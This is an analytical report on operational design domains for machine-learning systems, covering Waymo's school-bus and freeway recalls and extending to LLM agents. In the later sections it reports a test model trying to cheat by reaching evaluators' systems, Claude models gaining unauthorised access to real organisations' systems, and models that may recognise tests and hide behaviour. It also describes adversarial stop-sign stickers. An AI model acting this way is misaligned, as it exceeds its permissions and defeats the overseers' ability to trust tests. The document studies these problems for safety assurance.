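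Let x be an input and a its attributes. P(a) is how often those attributes occur in use, and P(x | a) is how often each input occurs among all those that share them. F(x) is 1 if the system fails on x and 0 if it does not. The overall probability of failure is then

f = Σₐ P(a) × Σₓ P(x | a) × F(x).

The inner sum is the failure rate of one cell. The ODD determines which values of a are allowed, but all three terms can still change. A hard winter changes P(a), a fashion for dark coats changes P(x | a), and a software update changes F. Any of these changes can raise the failure rate while the system stays inside its ODD.

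### Omitted attributes and shortcuts

Suppose a network looks for pedestrians on city streets at dusk, and the ODD has no attribute for clothing. The network misses 0.1% of people in light coats and 4% of people in dark ones. In summer 5% of coats are dark, so it misses 0.295% of pedestrians. In winter 60% are dark and it misses 2.44%, about eight times as many. All these pedestrians are in the same ODD cell, so a miss rate measured for that cell in summer would be misleadingly low for winter.

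Networks often learn shortcuts, features that predict the right answer in the training data for reasons unrelated to the task. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on X-rays from two American hospital systems. About 34% of the images from one showed pneumonia, against about 1% from the other, so recognising the hospital was a good way to guess the diagnosis. A network trained to identify the hospital was right more than 99.9% of the time.

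The researchers scored the pneumonia network by how often it ranked a patient with pneumonia above one without. It scored 0.931 on new images from the two hospital systems and 0.815 on images from a third. Ranking the images from the first two by hospital alone scored 0.861. An ODD of "frontal chest X-rays" would cover all three hospital systems, and tests on images from the first two would not have exposed the drop in score at the third.

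*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* would classify the third system's images as novelties, which means the ODD lacks a parameter it needs. It is difficult to know which parameter to add. The hospital is an obvious candidate in hindsight, but a shortcut can also be a texture or a camera setting that has no everyday name.

### Networks with equal scores

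Training starts from random numbers, so repeating it on the same data produces a different network. If several networks pass the same tests but behave differently elsewhere, the task is underspecified, meaning the data and the test score don't determine which behaviour the developer gets.

For *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point. Accuracy averaged 75.9% on the standard test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on pixelated versions of the images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. If the scores are normally distributed, the best and worst of the 50 would typically differ by about half a point on the standard test and 11 points on the pixelated one.

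A developer who looked only at the standard test would have no reason to prefer one of these networks to another. An ODD that permits low-resolution images would permit all 50. A regulator should therefore approve a particular set of trained weights rather than the data and training procedure, since approving those would cover networks that nobody has tested. Stress tests help choose between the networks, but only for stresses that someone thought to include.

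### Small changes to the input

Some failures depend on changes so small or so specific that no reasonable ODD would mention them. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, calculated where to put black and white stickers on a stop sign so that a classifier would read it as a 45 mph speed limit. The classifier made this mistake in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. It was a research model that handled cropped pictures of signs, and a complete vehicle has other sources of information. But the road, weather and light were ordinary, and a person would still have recognised the sign.

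This limits how far random testing can support an approval. If a vehicle reads 3,000 randomly chosen stop signs correctly, the 3/n bound caps its error rate at 0.1% for signs drawn from the same source. An attacker who puts stickers on signs chooses the rare inputs on which F(x) = 1, so the 0.1% bound no longer applies. Accidental changes, such as graffiti or a film of dirt, are less dangerous because nobody has optimised them, but they may occasionally have a similar effect.

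### Retraining

An update can change the system's behaviour while the ODD stays the same. D'Amour and colleagues' results suggest a rough minimum for this change, because their networks shared the same data and design. The difference in accuracy on pixelated images between two such networks has a standard deviation of about 3.4 points (√2 times the standard deviation of 2.4 points across networks). New data or a new design would normally increase this variation.

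An updated system can score better overall and still fail tests that the old version passed. Suppose the old version fails 100 of 10,000 tests and the new one fails 80. The update may have fixed 70 failures and introduced 50. If most of those 50 involve children crossing in front of buses, the new version could be more dangerous. Developers have to compare the two versions test by test to find out.

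### More snow, same ODD

The overall failure rate can also rise because the mix of conditions changes, even if the software and each cell's failure rate stay the same. The vehicle in the earlier example, which drives in dry weather, rain and snow, fails 0.000118 times per hour when snow makes up 1% of its hours. If that share rises to 10%, and the dry and rainy hours shrink in proportion, the rate becomes 0.001016 per hour. The vehicle then fails about 8.6 times as often, or once in roughly 980 hours instead of once in 8,500, without leaving its ODD.

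This is the easiest of the five problems to control, provided that snow is a listed attribute. The operator can log the hours spent in each condition, and the approval can limit their shares. For a target of one failure in 5,000 hours, the largest acceptable share of snow is

(0.0002 − 0.0000182) / (0.01 − 0.0000182) = 1.8%.

A regulator could instead apply the target to each condition separately, which would have ruled out snow from the start. Neither measure helps with dark coats, because the operator has no record of them.

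### Waymo and stopped school buses

The official record on Waymo's deployed robotaxis is unusually full. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an incident in Atlanta on 22 September 2025, when a driverless Waymo car came upon a stopped school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, and continued past the stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October.

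Waymo explained the failure in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 driving systems. The software already had a feature that kept the car from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. Between 5 and 17 November, it installed an update that stopped the software from prioritising clearing the way over staying stopped.

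This resembles what Bloomfield and Rushby call a system failure, in which parts that each work as specified interact in a way nobody anticipated. Clearing the way for a bus is sensible, and the new prediction method may have been better on average. Waymo didn't say whether it had retrained a network or rewritten conventional code, so the case is firm evidence about updates but weaker evidence about learning.

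In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman disputes that a fault in restarting explains the failures, because many of the videos show cars that never visibly stopped or slowed. Koopman suspects the cause was a change to end-to-end machine learning, in which one network handles most of the driving task, but presents this as speculation.

The violations continued after the update. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the American accident investigator, describes one in Austin on 12 January 2026. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the bus too. A human error contributed to the violation,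 so fixing the prediction software alone would not have prevented it.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the remedy had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the update was complete. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports Waymo's reply that it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026. That is encouraging, but some violations may go uncited, because a citation requires a camera or a witness and not every school bus carries cameras.

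### Whether the buses were inside the ODD

California requires Waymo to declare its ODD to the state. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) includes freeways, city streets and rural roads, all speed limits, all hours, and all rain and fog. It excludes driverless operation when snow or ice has widely accumulated on the road. The Austin incident happened at about 7:55 a.m. on a dry city street with a 35 mph limit, in clear weather and daylight. The car was a Jaguar I-Pace, one of the two models the declaration covers. The incident met every listed condition except the map, which shows only California.

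The declaration has no entry for school buses. Read in restrictive mode, it would exclude them, but it would also exclude pedestrians and cyclists, so Waymo can hardly have meant it that way. Waymo had also written software specifically for encounters with school buses, so its designers clearly expected the car to meet them.

For Texas and Georgia, this remains an inference from a Californian document. NHTSA asked Waymo for its ODD in each area and whether each vehicle had been inside it at the time (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). Unless Waymo's answer reveals an exclusion for buses, the best reading is that the cars were inside their ODD but outside the region of acceptable performance. In that case, D ⊆ R was false, though the declaration may have accurately described what Waymo designed the cars to do.

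### Adding attributes

The most direct response is to write a better ODD. An attribute for the hospital would expose the X-ray shortcut, and an attribute for clothing would separate dark coats from light ones. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* also allows attributes for brightness, contrast and blur, which describe the image rather than the scene. A limit on blur would have excluded the images from the drone's taped lens.

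An ODD attribute can also be too coarse. Waymo's ODD includes all rain, but rainfall does not determine how much water is standing on the road. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo acknowledged that on faster roads its vehicles might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane. An entry for standing water would have given testers a reason to look for this failure.

Adding two more attributes with five bands each would increase the number of cells from 9.8 million to 244 million, with the same number of test results spread across them. More attributes also would not solve the problems of underspecification or retraining, because two networks can behave differently on inputs with identical attributes, however long the list is. Excluding stop signs with stickers from the domain would be useless unless the vehicle could recognise the stickers, and a vehicle that could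 do so reliably would probably not be fooled by them.

### Narrowing the ODD

When nobody knows how to fix a failure quickly, the operator can keep the system away from the conditions that cause it. Waymo had done this for flooding by 20 April 2026, tightening its weather limits and updating its maps as an interim remedy, according to NHTSA (2026).

Waymo used the same approach on freeways. In June 2026 it recalled 3,871 systems that could enter a closed construction zone and keep driving at speed, and it restricted freeway driving while it worked on a remedy (NHTSA, 2026). It updated the software and returned to freeways later that month. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight new closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, all without collisions or injuries. California then barred Waymo from its freeways,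 and the company withdrew from freeways nationwide.

The restriction protected road workers while it lasted, regardless of what had caused the failures. It worked because freeways are on the map and a car can plan a route that avoids them. The failures returned when Waymo expanded its operations again, relying on a software fix that proved inadequate.

A stopped school bus is harder to avoid because it can be on almost any street. Koopman argues that after the early incidents Waymo should have excluded stopped buses, by staying away from them where possible and shutting down safely when it met one. Austin's school district asked for a simpler limit, that Waymo not operate driverless cars while children travel to and from school. Tanya Topka, NHTSA's director of defect investigations, asked Waymo whether it had complied, noting that the district had documented 19 violations. According to Axios'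 *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo declined to suspend service because it believed its software fixes were sufficient. The later incidents suggest that granting the district's request would have been safer.

Waymo defended its record by comparing its cars with human drivers. Koopman replies that Austin had recorded 24 violations by a fleet of about 200 cars, or 12 per 100 cars, while the rate for human drivers was nearer 1%. This comparison is rough because it ignores distance. A robotaxi that drives ten times as far as a private car during school hours would have about ten times as many chances to pass a bus, which would account for most of the difference. Koopman's stronger point is that about 98% of the human drivers who received a violation did not receive a second, whereas violations by the same driving software continued.

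### Redundancy

Developers can also add a second component that is unlikely to fail on the same inputs. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft along the centre of the runway after touchdown. It has cameras on the nose and both wings, and neural networks estimate the aircraft's heading and distance from the centre line. The researchers assume the system needs level A, the most demanding assurance level, so that they can test their method of arguing for safety on a difficult case.

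Using several cameras protects against a dirty lens or a broken cable, but it protects much less against errors by the networks that process the images if those networks were trained on similar images. Suppose each of two networks fails once in 1,000 landings, and 10% of each network's failures have a cause that makes both fail, such as an unusual runway surface that neither saw in training. Both then fail together about once in 10,000 landings, which is 100 times as often as if they failed independently.

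Underspecification can be useful because networks trained from different starting points tend to disagree on some of the inputs they handle badly, so disagreement can serve as a warning. But if the training data contain a strong shortcut, all the networks may learn it and agree on the wrong answer. Real diversity therefore needs different data or a different kind of sensor. A digital map of stop signs, for example, would still show the car where to stop if a sign were covered in stickers, but it would not include a temporary sign put up that morning.

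### A simple component around the learned one

A guard is a simpler component that checks or overrides the learned one. It can be effective against all five problems because its behaviour need not change when the network changes. Paul and colleagues place a requirement on the flight management system that receives their networks' output. Such a system could, for instance, reject an estimated heading that jumps by 10° between two images. Engineers could verify this check completely. It would catch a sudden error but not a network that consistently put the centre line two metres too far left.

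The obvious guard for school buses is a rule that the car must not move until the stop arm has folded back. Engineers could easily prove that the software follows this rule, but the car still has to detect the arm. Bloomfield and Rushby identify this dependence on perception as the main limit on guards for systems such as self-driving cars, since checking what the car does often requires perceiving other road users, which also takes machine learning. They propose layers of guards, with learned guards in the first layers and conventionally engineered ones at the bottom.

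Koopman offers two ways to rely less on perception. The car could treat every stopped school bus as if children were getting on or off, so it would have to recognise the bus but not its signals. It could also avoid scheduled stops around the published times, which needs only a clock, a map and a timetable. Retraining the network would not affect this second rule. But the rule would keep cars off many streets at busy times, and would not help when a bus is running half an hour late.

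### Field evidence and retesting

Experience in service can reveal failures that nobody listed, as it did in Atlanta, but it can be a poor guide to the next version. Waymo's software had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, before the release that caused the recall. Koopman concludes that miles driven on older versions say little about the current one. That conclusion is too broad for parts of the system that have not changed, such as the brakes, but it was correct for encounters with school buses.

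Counting only the current version's miles leaves much less evidence. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week. The August release was in broad use from mid-September until its replacement began on 5 November, so the fleet drove roughly 14 million miles on it. If a type of failure never occurred in those miles, the 3/n bound limits its rate to one per 4.7 million miles. With 100 million miles, the limit would be one per 33 million.

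Retesting after each update can make up part of the difference. Staging 300 varied encounters with school buses would limit the rate of illegal passes to 1% if the car made no mistakes, and would take days rather than months. The same tests would help with underspecification, since the developer could run them on several trained networks and discard the ones that fail. Waymo did validate its November update before releasing it, and violations still followed. Tests of the car alone would also have missed the remote assistant's wrong answer, so the tests have to include the people who support the system. (A general-purpose model adds a further complication, because it may recognise that someone is testing it.)

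Logging hours in service works best against changes in how often conditions occur within the domain. It does little against deliberate attacks, because a year of driving without stickers on stop signs provides no evidence of how the system will behave when someone adds them.

### Narrowing an ODD on paper

If a narrower ODD can lower an assurance tier, a developer has a reason to exclude difficult conditions on paper while its system still encounters them in practice. Suppose a fleet encounters 1,000 stopped school buses and illegally passes 1% of them, which makes ten violations. If the manufacturer then excludes stopped school buses from the ODD and changes nothing else, violations inside the ODD fall from ten to zero, but the cars still illegally pass ten buses. If the operator also cancels trips during the school run and so avoids 90% of the buses, the expected number of illegal passes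 falls to one.

The two cases look identical in a report that covers only failures inside the ODD. A regulator can tell them apart by counting every hour the system drove and every failure in those hours, whether inside or outside the ODD. The tier should then depend on the exposure in that record. A new system has no such record, so its developer should have to show how the vehicle or the operator will enforce each exclusion.

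Some tiering methods already guard against this tactic. SORA gives no credit for a promise to fly slowly, and ISO 26262 lowers the shuttle's exposure rating only if cancelling services actually keeps it off the ice. These methods are weakest where they rely on a declaration, as in SORA's lowest grade of sheltering.

A developer could also divide one large ODD into several small ones. Suppose a regulator allows each approved service at most one serious failure a year, and a company runs ten city districts as separate services with 0.3 expected failures each. Every district passes, although the expected total for the city is three. A limit per hour of driving removes the incentive to split, because splitting doesn't change the rate.

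Developers may prefer a broad ODD where a narrow one brings no reward. Waymo's Californian declaration covers nearly every road and kind of weather, and reserves the company's right to restrict its cars further at particular times or places. This gives Waymo commercial freedom, but the public cannot tell from the declaration which conditions the cars are avoiding on a given day. A narrower declaration would not have kept the school-bus incidents out of NHTSA's investigation either, because the regulator defined the behaviour under investigation as passing a school bus while the driving system was in use, and asked about the ODD separately.

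## Operating domains for general-purpose models and agents

Waymo's declared ODD is broad, but it covers only driving. A large language model (LLM) can explain a rash, draft a contract or write software for people its developer never meets. The developer can hardly list the operating conditions without knowing what the model will be used for. The problem gets harder when someone connects the model to tools, such as a web browser or a robot's motors, making it an agent that can take actions as well as answer questions.

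### An ODD for each application

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that nobody can assess the risk of a general model without a specified use, because it has too many possible applications. Aviation authorities approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and have no procedure for a generic vehicle. Khlaaf would treat models the same way, so a company that offers one model for medicine, law and education would carry out three risk assessments, each with its own ODD. The EU AI Act's concept of "intended purpose" also ties assessment to a use, but Khlaaf's ODD is more detailed.

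It has five categories. The table fills them in for an invented chatbot on a clinic's website, which tells adults with stomach pain whether to call an ambulance, book an appointment or wait.

| Category | What it covers | Entry for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Application or domain | The field and the task | Human health: how urgently an adult with stomach pain needs care |
| Users and agents | People who use, supervise or train the system, or whose data it uses | Patients, a nurse who reviews every "wait" answer, the clinic, and people whose records are in the training data |
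| Vector | Parts and interfaces through which harm can arise | Typed messages, training data, the model, the website |
| Protected characteristics | Groups that the system might harm disproportionately | Age, sex, pregnancy, disability, language |
| Assets | What the organisation could lose or expose | Patient records, the nurse's time, the clinic's computers |

Assessors look for hazards in combinations of entries. If they combine pregnancy with training data, for example, they may notice that the records include few pregnant patients, so the chatbot could tell a woman with an ectopic pregnancy to wait. One of Khlaaf's examples is a skin-cancer classifier that misses cancers on darker skin for the same reason. The assessors rate each hazard's severity and likelihood, propose mitigations, and then rate the hazard again.

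Khlaaf does not explain how to find the likelihood, and calls this an open problem. One example in the paper rates a language model's biased output as "occasional", which means a probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. If that range applied to each of 100,000 consultations a year, the chatbot would give between 100 and 10,000 harmful answers a year, which is too wide a range for a regulator to choose an assurance tier.

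The categories are also better for finding hazards than for drawing a boundary. No conversation can be outside the category "assets" in the way that a car can be outside its ODD when it snows. The application entry is the closest to an operating condition, but it is still vague. For example, a patient whose stomach hurts after swallowing a packet of pills would fit an entry for stomach pain but needs a different kind of help.

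### Conditions that software can check before the task

Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, proposes a much stricter ODD, which must be a condition on the input that the developer declares in advance and that software can check before the task starts. "Polynomial equations of degree 4 or lower with real coefficients" qualifies, but "whatever the solver happens to solve" does not, because a claim of success throughout that domain would be true by definition.

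The requirement is part of a scale for grading methods that check an LLM's answers.

| Level | What the check relies on | What a pass guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The model's own statement that it is right | Nothing |
| L1 | Rules taken from the text of the task | The answer matches the rules |
| L2 | Independent facts, such as known answers or measurements | Each proposed answer is correct |
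| L3 | A formal procedure that can settle one property | Nothing is missing, within the ODD |
| L4 | A formal procedure for a whole class of properties | Nothing is missing, across that class |
| L5 | A procedure for every property | Impossible |

In one of Yin's tests, a maths problem had two answers, 0 and 2, and the system proposed only 2. An L2 check substituted 2 into the problem and passed the answer. An L3 check would solve for all the answers and find that 0 was missing. It can do this only for equations its solver covers, so the guarantee needs an ODD.

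Medical diagnosis stops at L2 because no formal procedure can list everything that might be wrong with a patient. A developer can still reach L3 for a small part of the task. Yin uses the Alvarado score, a published rule that estimates the risk of appendicitis from eight findings. The ODD covers records in which all eight fields are present and hold a number or a yes/no value. In a case with missing findings, the program gave a score range of 3 to 8, which was too wide to support a diagnosis.

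This ODD is easy to check, but it guarantees only that the program applies the rule correctly. A woman with a twisted ovary can have all eight fields filled in and get a correctly calculated score that points to the wrong disease. The developer still needs evidence from patients to show that the system performs acceptably inside the domain (D ⊆ R).

Yin says that a higher level does not mean fewer errors. An LLM alone solved all 20 problems in each of three runs, while a system that added checks solved 16, 15 and 13. Assessors may also disagree about a system's level. Separate LLM raters using detailed rules agreed well with each other but only moderately with Yin, and no independent human raters have tried the scale.

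Yin's test for an accurate boundary suits mathematics better than safety. It gives the checker difficult cases just outside the ODD, where the guarantee should fail. But cautious engineers leave a safety margin, so a vehicle whose ODD requires at least 100 m of visibility may still drive well at 95 m. That vehicle would fail Yin's test because of its margin.

### An agent's ODD and its autonomy

A condition on the input is not enough for an agent, because its safety also depends on the surroundings in which it acts. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, therefore define the ODD of an LLM agent as a certified subset of the states the world could be in while the agent works. Their example is a robot in a care home. A caregiver asks it to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, check on the residents, bring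 water if needed and leave people alone during rest periods. The ODD has five dimensions:

- physical, such as the layout of the building and any obstacles;
- perceptual, such as visibility and which sensors are available;
- contextual, such as the time of day and how many people are present;
- governance, meaning who may authorise what, and which policies apply where;
- social, such as privacy and roles that only certain people may perform.

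Someone who writes ODDs for vehicles would recognize the first three. The last two make permission part of the domain, so a corridor that the robot could cross safely is outside its ODD at hours when the care home's rules forbid crossing it.

A separate limit, the autonomy envelope, specifies the agent's level of autonomy inside the ODD, the actions and tools it may use, and how long it may run before a checkpoint. An agent that manages the clinic's appointments might be allowed to propose changes but not make them, to use the calendar but not email, and to work for ten minutes before a person checks the result. If conditions get worse, the envelope must shrink. This scheme keeps operating conditions and autonomy separate, whereas SAE's levels combine them into one scale.

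Three layers enforce the limits. The user layer checks the plan against the instructions, policies and ethical rules before the robot observes anything. In the care home, it would reject a plan to enter a room during a rest period. The operational layer then checks that conditions are within the ODD and sets the operating envelope. It blocks Room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way, and imposes a speed limit in a poorly lit corridor. The functional layer controls the robot's movements as they happen and halts it when a resident steps into its path.

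### The joint safety of three layers

The task is safe only if every layer does its job. Let F₁, F₂ and F₃ be the events in which the user, operational and functional layers fail. The probability that at least one fails cannot exceed the sum of the three probabilities, because the sum counts any overlap more than once:

P(F₁ or F₂ or F₃) ≤ P(F₁) + P(F₂) + P(F₃).

This gives a lower bound on joint safety:

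P(safe) ≥ 1 − P(F₁) − P(F₂) − P(F₃).

If each of three layers works 99% of the time, all three work at once at least 1 − 0.03 = 97% of the time, whether or not their failures are independent. Independent failures would give 0.99³ = 97.03%, and layers that always fail together would give 99%.

The failure probabilities add up because each layer deals with a different danger, and one failure is enough to make a task unsafe. If one layer backed up another, both would have to fail, and their probabilities would multiply if the failures were independent. The bound also weakens quickly over repeated tasks. At 3% per task, it reaches 102% after 34 tasks and so guarantees nothing about the whole series, although independent tasks would still have a 36% chance of all being safe.

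Bensalem and colleagues illustrate the bound with layers at 95%, 90% and 92%, figures loosely based on published results for similar components. The bound is 77%, so up to 23 tasks in 100 could be unsafe. They also give a second bound, which adds back the probability that each pair of layers fails together. They call it a lower bound, but it is an upper bound. In their example it gives 83.0%, more than the 82.6% they calculate as the exact value. For three 99% layers that always fail together, it gives 100%, when the true figure is 99%. Adding back only two of the three pairs would make it a valid lower bound.

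The layer probabilities are hard to measure. Each step an agent takes depends on the earlier ones, so a developer cannot count 300 steps as 300 independent trials. The developer can count whole tasks instead, but only if the agent starts each one with no memory of previous tasks. Replacing the underlying model also requires new measurements. Bensalem and colleagues therefore describe the bounds as a target for certification and say they are not yet certificates.

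### Whether an agent needs three layers

The paper's title describes the three layers as "structurally required". The argument rests on when information becomes available. The instructions exist before the task begins, but the state of the world is known only after the robot has sensed it, and the robot's path only once it is moving. A check made at one of these points cannot use information that arrives later. This part of the argument is convincing, and it rules out relying on a single filter for the LLM's text, because such a filter cannot detect that somebody has moved the furniture in Room 18.

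The step from three kinds of information to three layers is weaker. It assumes the agent must check its permission before it observes the world. The stated reason is that physical actions are often irreversible, but this only justifies checking permission before acting. A robot could observe first, check its permission and the conditions together, and then move under continuous control, so two stages would be enough. Observing first is sometimes better, since a rule against entering during rest periods should probably not apply if the resident has fallen.

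Bensalem and colleagues would reply that a successful two-stage design actually has three stages, with a hidden boundary between two of them. But if every counterexample is explained this way, the claim that three stages are necessary gives developers little guidance on how to build an agent. Bensalem and colleagues also expect multi-agent systems to need a further layer that traces instructions back to an authorised person. Their third layer deals with collisions and forces, so a developer would have to reinterpret it for an agent that only edits files.

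The better argument for separate layers is that assessors can test each one and find the weak one. If failing sensors reduce the operational layer in their example from 90% to 75%, the bound falls from 77% to 62%. Improving the other two layers to 99% then raises it only to 73%.

### Validated deployment

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents. One of them, validated deployment, is close to a tiering rule, under which developers and deployers should match their tests and release criteria to the agent's autonomy, the sensitivity of its domain, and its range of capabilities. An agent that drafts replies for a nurse would therefore need less evidence than one that sends them, even if both use the same model.

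Under the Singapore principle, the agent's developer builds the tests, the deployer decides how much autonomy to allow and when to change it, and outside evaluators check the agent in realistic surroundings. Approval also has to continue after release. One cloud provider's scheme starts agents under mandatory human oversight and automatically reduces their autonomy after a security event. This resembles SORA's route to a higher tier through flying hours, but SORA specifies the number of hours, while the Singapore principle gives no such figures. Two deployers could therefore follow it in good faith and require very different amounts of evidence.

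### Open-ended language

A rain sensor measures one quantity, but deciding whether a message is inside a chatbot's ODD requires understanding the message. The obvious tool for this is another language model, which also makes mistakes. Bensalem and colleagues cite measurements in which leading LLMs failed to recognize about 12% of plainly worded out-of-domain questions, and about 71% of those altered to evade detection. If 2,000 of the clinic's 100,000 yearly consultations are outside the chatbot's ODD, a 12% miss rate means it would answer about 240 of them by mistake, even if no one tried to fool it.

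Some of the relevant conditions are not in the text. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a request to rewrite a passage, which may come from someone improving their English or from someone disguising plagiarism. The request can be identical in both cases, so the system cannot tell the two apart from the wording alone.

The variety of language also makes rare failures hard to remove. Bloomfield and Rushby borrow an example from Koopman that compares two systems. One has 100 serious faults, each appearing once in 100 million requests. The other has 100,000 faults, each appearing once in 100 billion. Both systems fail once in a million requests. After a billion requests, the first system's developer has seen practically every fault and can fix them all. The second system's developer has seen about 1% of the faults, so fixing those lowers the failure rate by only about 1%. A system that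 handles ordinary language is probably closer to the second.

A developer can avoid much of this by restricting the input. If the clinic replaces free text with an eight-question form, ordinary software can check every answer against the ODD. The patient can then mention the pills only if one of the questions covers them.

### Agents that change their own conditions

An agent can change the conditions in which it operates, whereas a car cannot change the weather. The agent can install a program, open an account or persuade a colleague to grant access, and any of these may take it outside its ODD. If each action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so, an agent has about a 5% chance of leaving its ODD during a task of 500 actions. An agent that meets an obstacle may also search for a way around it, which makes leaving the ODD more likely than this estimate.

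The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) observed such a search in a cybersecurity test that an error had made impossible to solve. According to AISI, the model tried so persistently to cheat that it used an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems. The attempt caused no damage.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during tests. The company later found a fourth case. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic explained that it had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. It judged their behaviour misaligned because they discounted evidence that their environment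 was real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

In these four cases the encountered conditions were outside the declared ones from the start (E ⊄ D), and the models carried on despite signs of this. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that in a separate incident at AISI, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access before it took a series of unauthorised actions. The test was meant to include the live internet, so this incident is more like the Waymo school bus case, where the system performed unacceptably in conditions it was supposed to handle.

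The rate of such incidents depends on the conditions under which they are counted. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic searched 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet, and later 481 million transcripts. If all four cases were in the smaller set, the rate is about 1 in 35,000 where access was possible and 1 in 120 million overall. The first rate is more relevant to an agent with internet access. Both rates may be too low, since the automated search initially missed the fourth case.

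Limits are most dependable when the agent cannot change them. A computer with no network connection keeps the agent off the internet, much as a separate flight termination system stops a drone at its boundary. SORA requires the strongest containment for drones with the least evidence of control. By the same reasoning, models tested without their usual safeguards, as these were, need the strongest isolation. A checkpoint every 50 actions would limit how long an exit goes unnoticed, provided the reviewer recognises it, but would not lower the 5% chance of an exit.

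An agent can also change itself by storing memories. Casper and Mindermann warn that after long use it may no longer behave as it did when it was approved. They recommend saving earlier states of its memory so that operators can restore them, and monitoring for drift independently of the agent's own reports. A runtime monitor that checks only the agent's surroundings would not detect this change.

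### Models that recognise tests

Test results support an approval only if the system behaves the same way in use. We can safely assume this of brakes, but a language model may detect signs that it is being tested. Casper and Mindermann list this "evaluation awareness" among the tendencies that now make safety testing harder in practice. A model that detects a test may understate its harmful capabilities or hide unintended behavior.

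Whether a system is being tested is, in effect, an attribute that the ODD leaves out. All test data have one value of this attribute and all real use has the other, so reweighting the results cannot correct for the difference. Suppose a model recognises 96% of tests and behaves perfectly in them, but fails 1% of the time in real use and in tests it doesn't recognise. In 3,000 tests, it would fail to recognise about 120 and would have a 30% chance of passing all 3,000. The 3/n bound would then put its failure rate at no more than 0.1%, a tenth of the true rate.

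This is a worst case, because considering that it may be in a test does not necessarily change a model's behavior. In Anthropic's incidents, models made the opposite error and treated real systems as a simulation. Developers therefore cannot solve the problem just by telling a model that its surroundings are real or that they are simulated. They can make tests more like ordinary work and check the results against records of actual use. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews, also includes monitoring during use and investigation after incidents in oversight, alongside audits before release.

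### Tiers based on capability

Developers of the most advanced ("frontier") models usually set tiers by capability in their safety frameworks. They choose thresholds in advance, such as a certain amount of help with biological weapons, and a model that crosses one needs more safeguards before release. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists "capability discovery" and threshold-based decisions among the features that distinguish AI safety cases from classical ones. Unlike engineers designing a brake, who know its purpose before they build it, AI developers learn much of what a model can do by testing it.

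Misuse is the strongest reason for capability tiers. Someone who wants a weapon will ignore the ODD of a clinic's chatbot. Casper and Mindermann point out that if a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, remove the safeguards and use the model without oversight. Capability tiers also suit agents that might leave their ODD, because the damage they can do outside it depends on their capabilities.

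A model-level assessment can also find faults that are too rare for any one application to reveal. A fault that occurs once in 10 million requests would appear about once every ten years in an application with a million requests a year, but about 100 times a year across a thousand such applications. For this reason, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a general-purpose model should perhaps have stronger assurance than a single application, although that assurance is harder to provide.

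Capability is a poor guide to reliability. The same model might recommend films and assess stomach pain. If it is wrong 1% of the time, the film service wastes a few evenings, while a medical service that assesses 100,000 patients a year gives 1,000 of them the wrong advice. A weaker model would fall into a lower capability tier but would probably make more medical mistakes, so it would need more scrutiny in the clinic. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) similarly treats frontier AI as safety-critical in deployment contexts where failure could kill people or seriously damage property.

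### Bloomfield and Rushby's position

Bloomfield and Rushby favour assessing AI systems by application. They consider it impossible to assure a general-purpose model without knowing where people will use it and what could go wrong there. Limiting a system to a specific function makes its hazards easier to predict and can remove some of them. For example, a medical advice system has no need to query its LLM about making chemical weapons, so its designers should make such queries impossible.

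Bloomfield and Rushby would place the main safeguards outside the model. Internal guardrails rely on the same picture of the situation as the rest of the model, so a misunderstanding can defeat both. They also fear that better models will make things worse, because application builders will come to trust the models and remove their own external checks.

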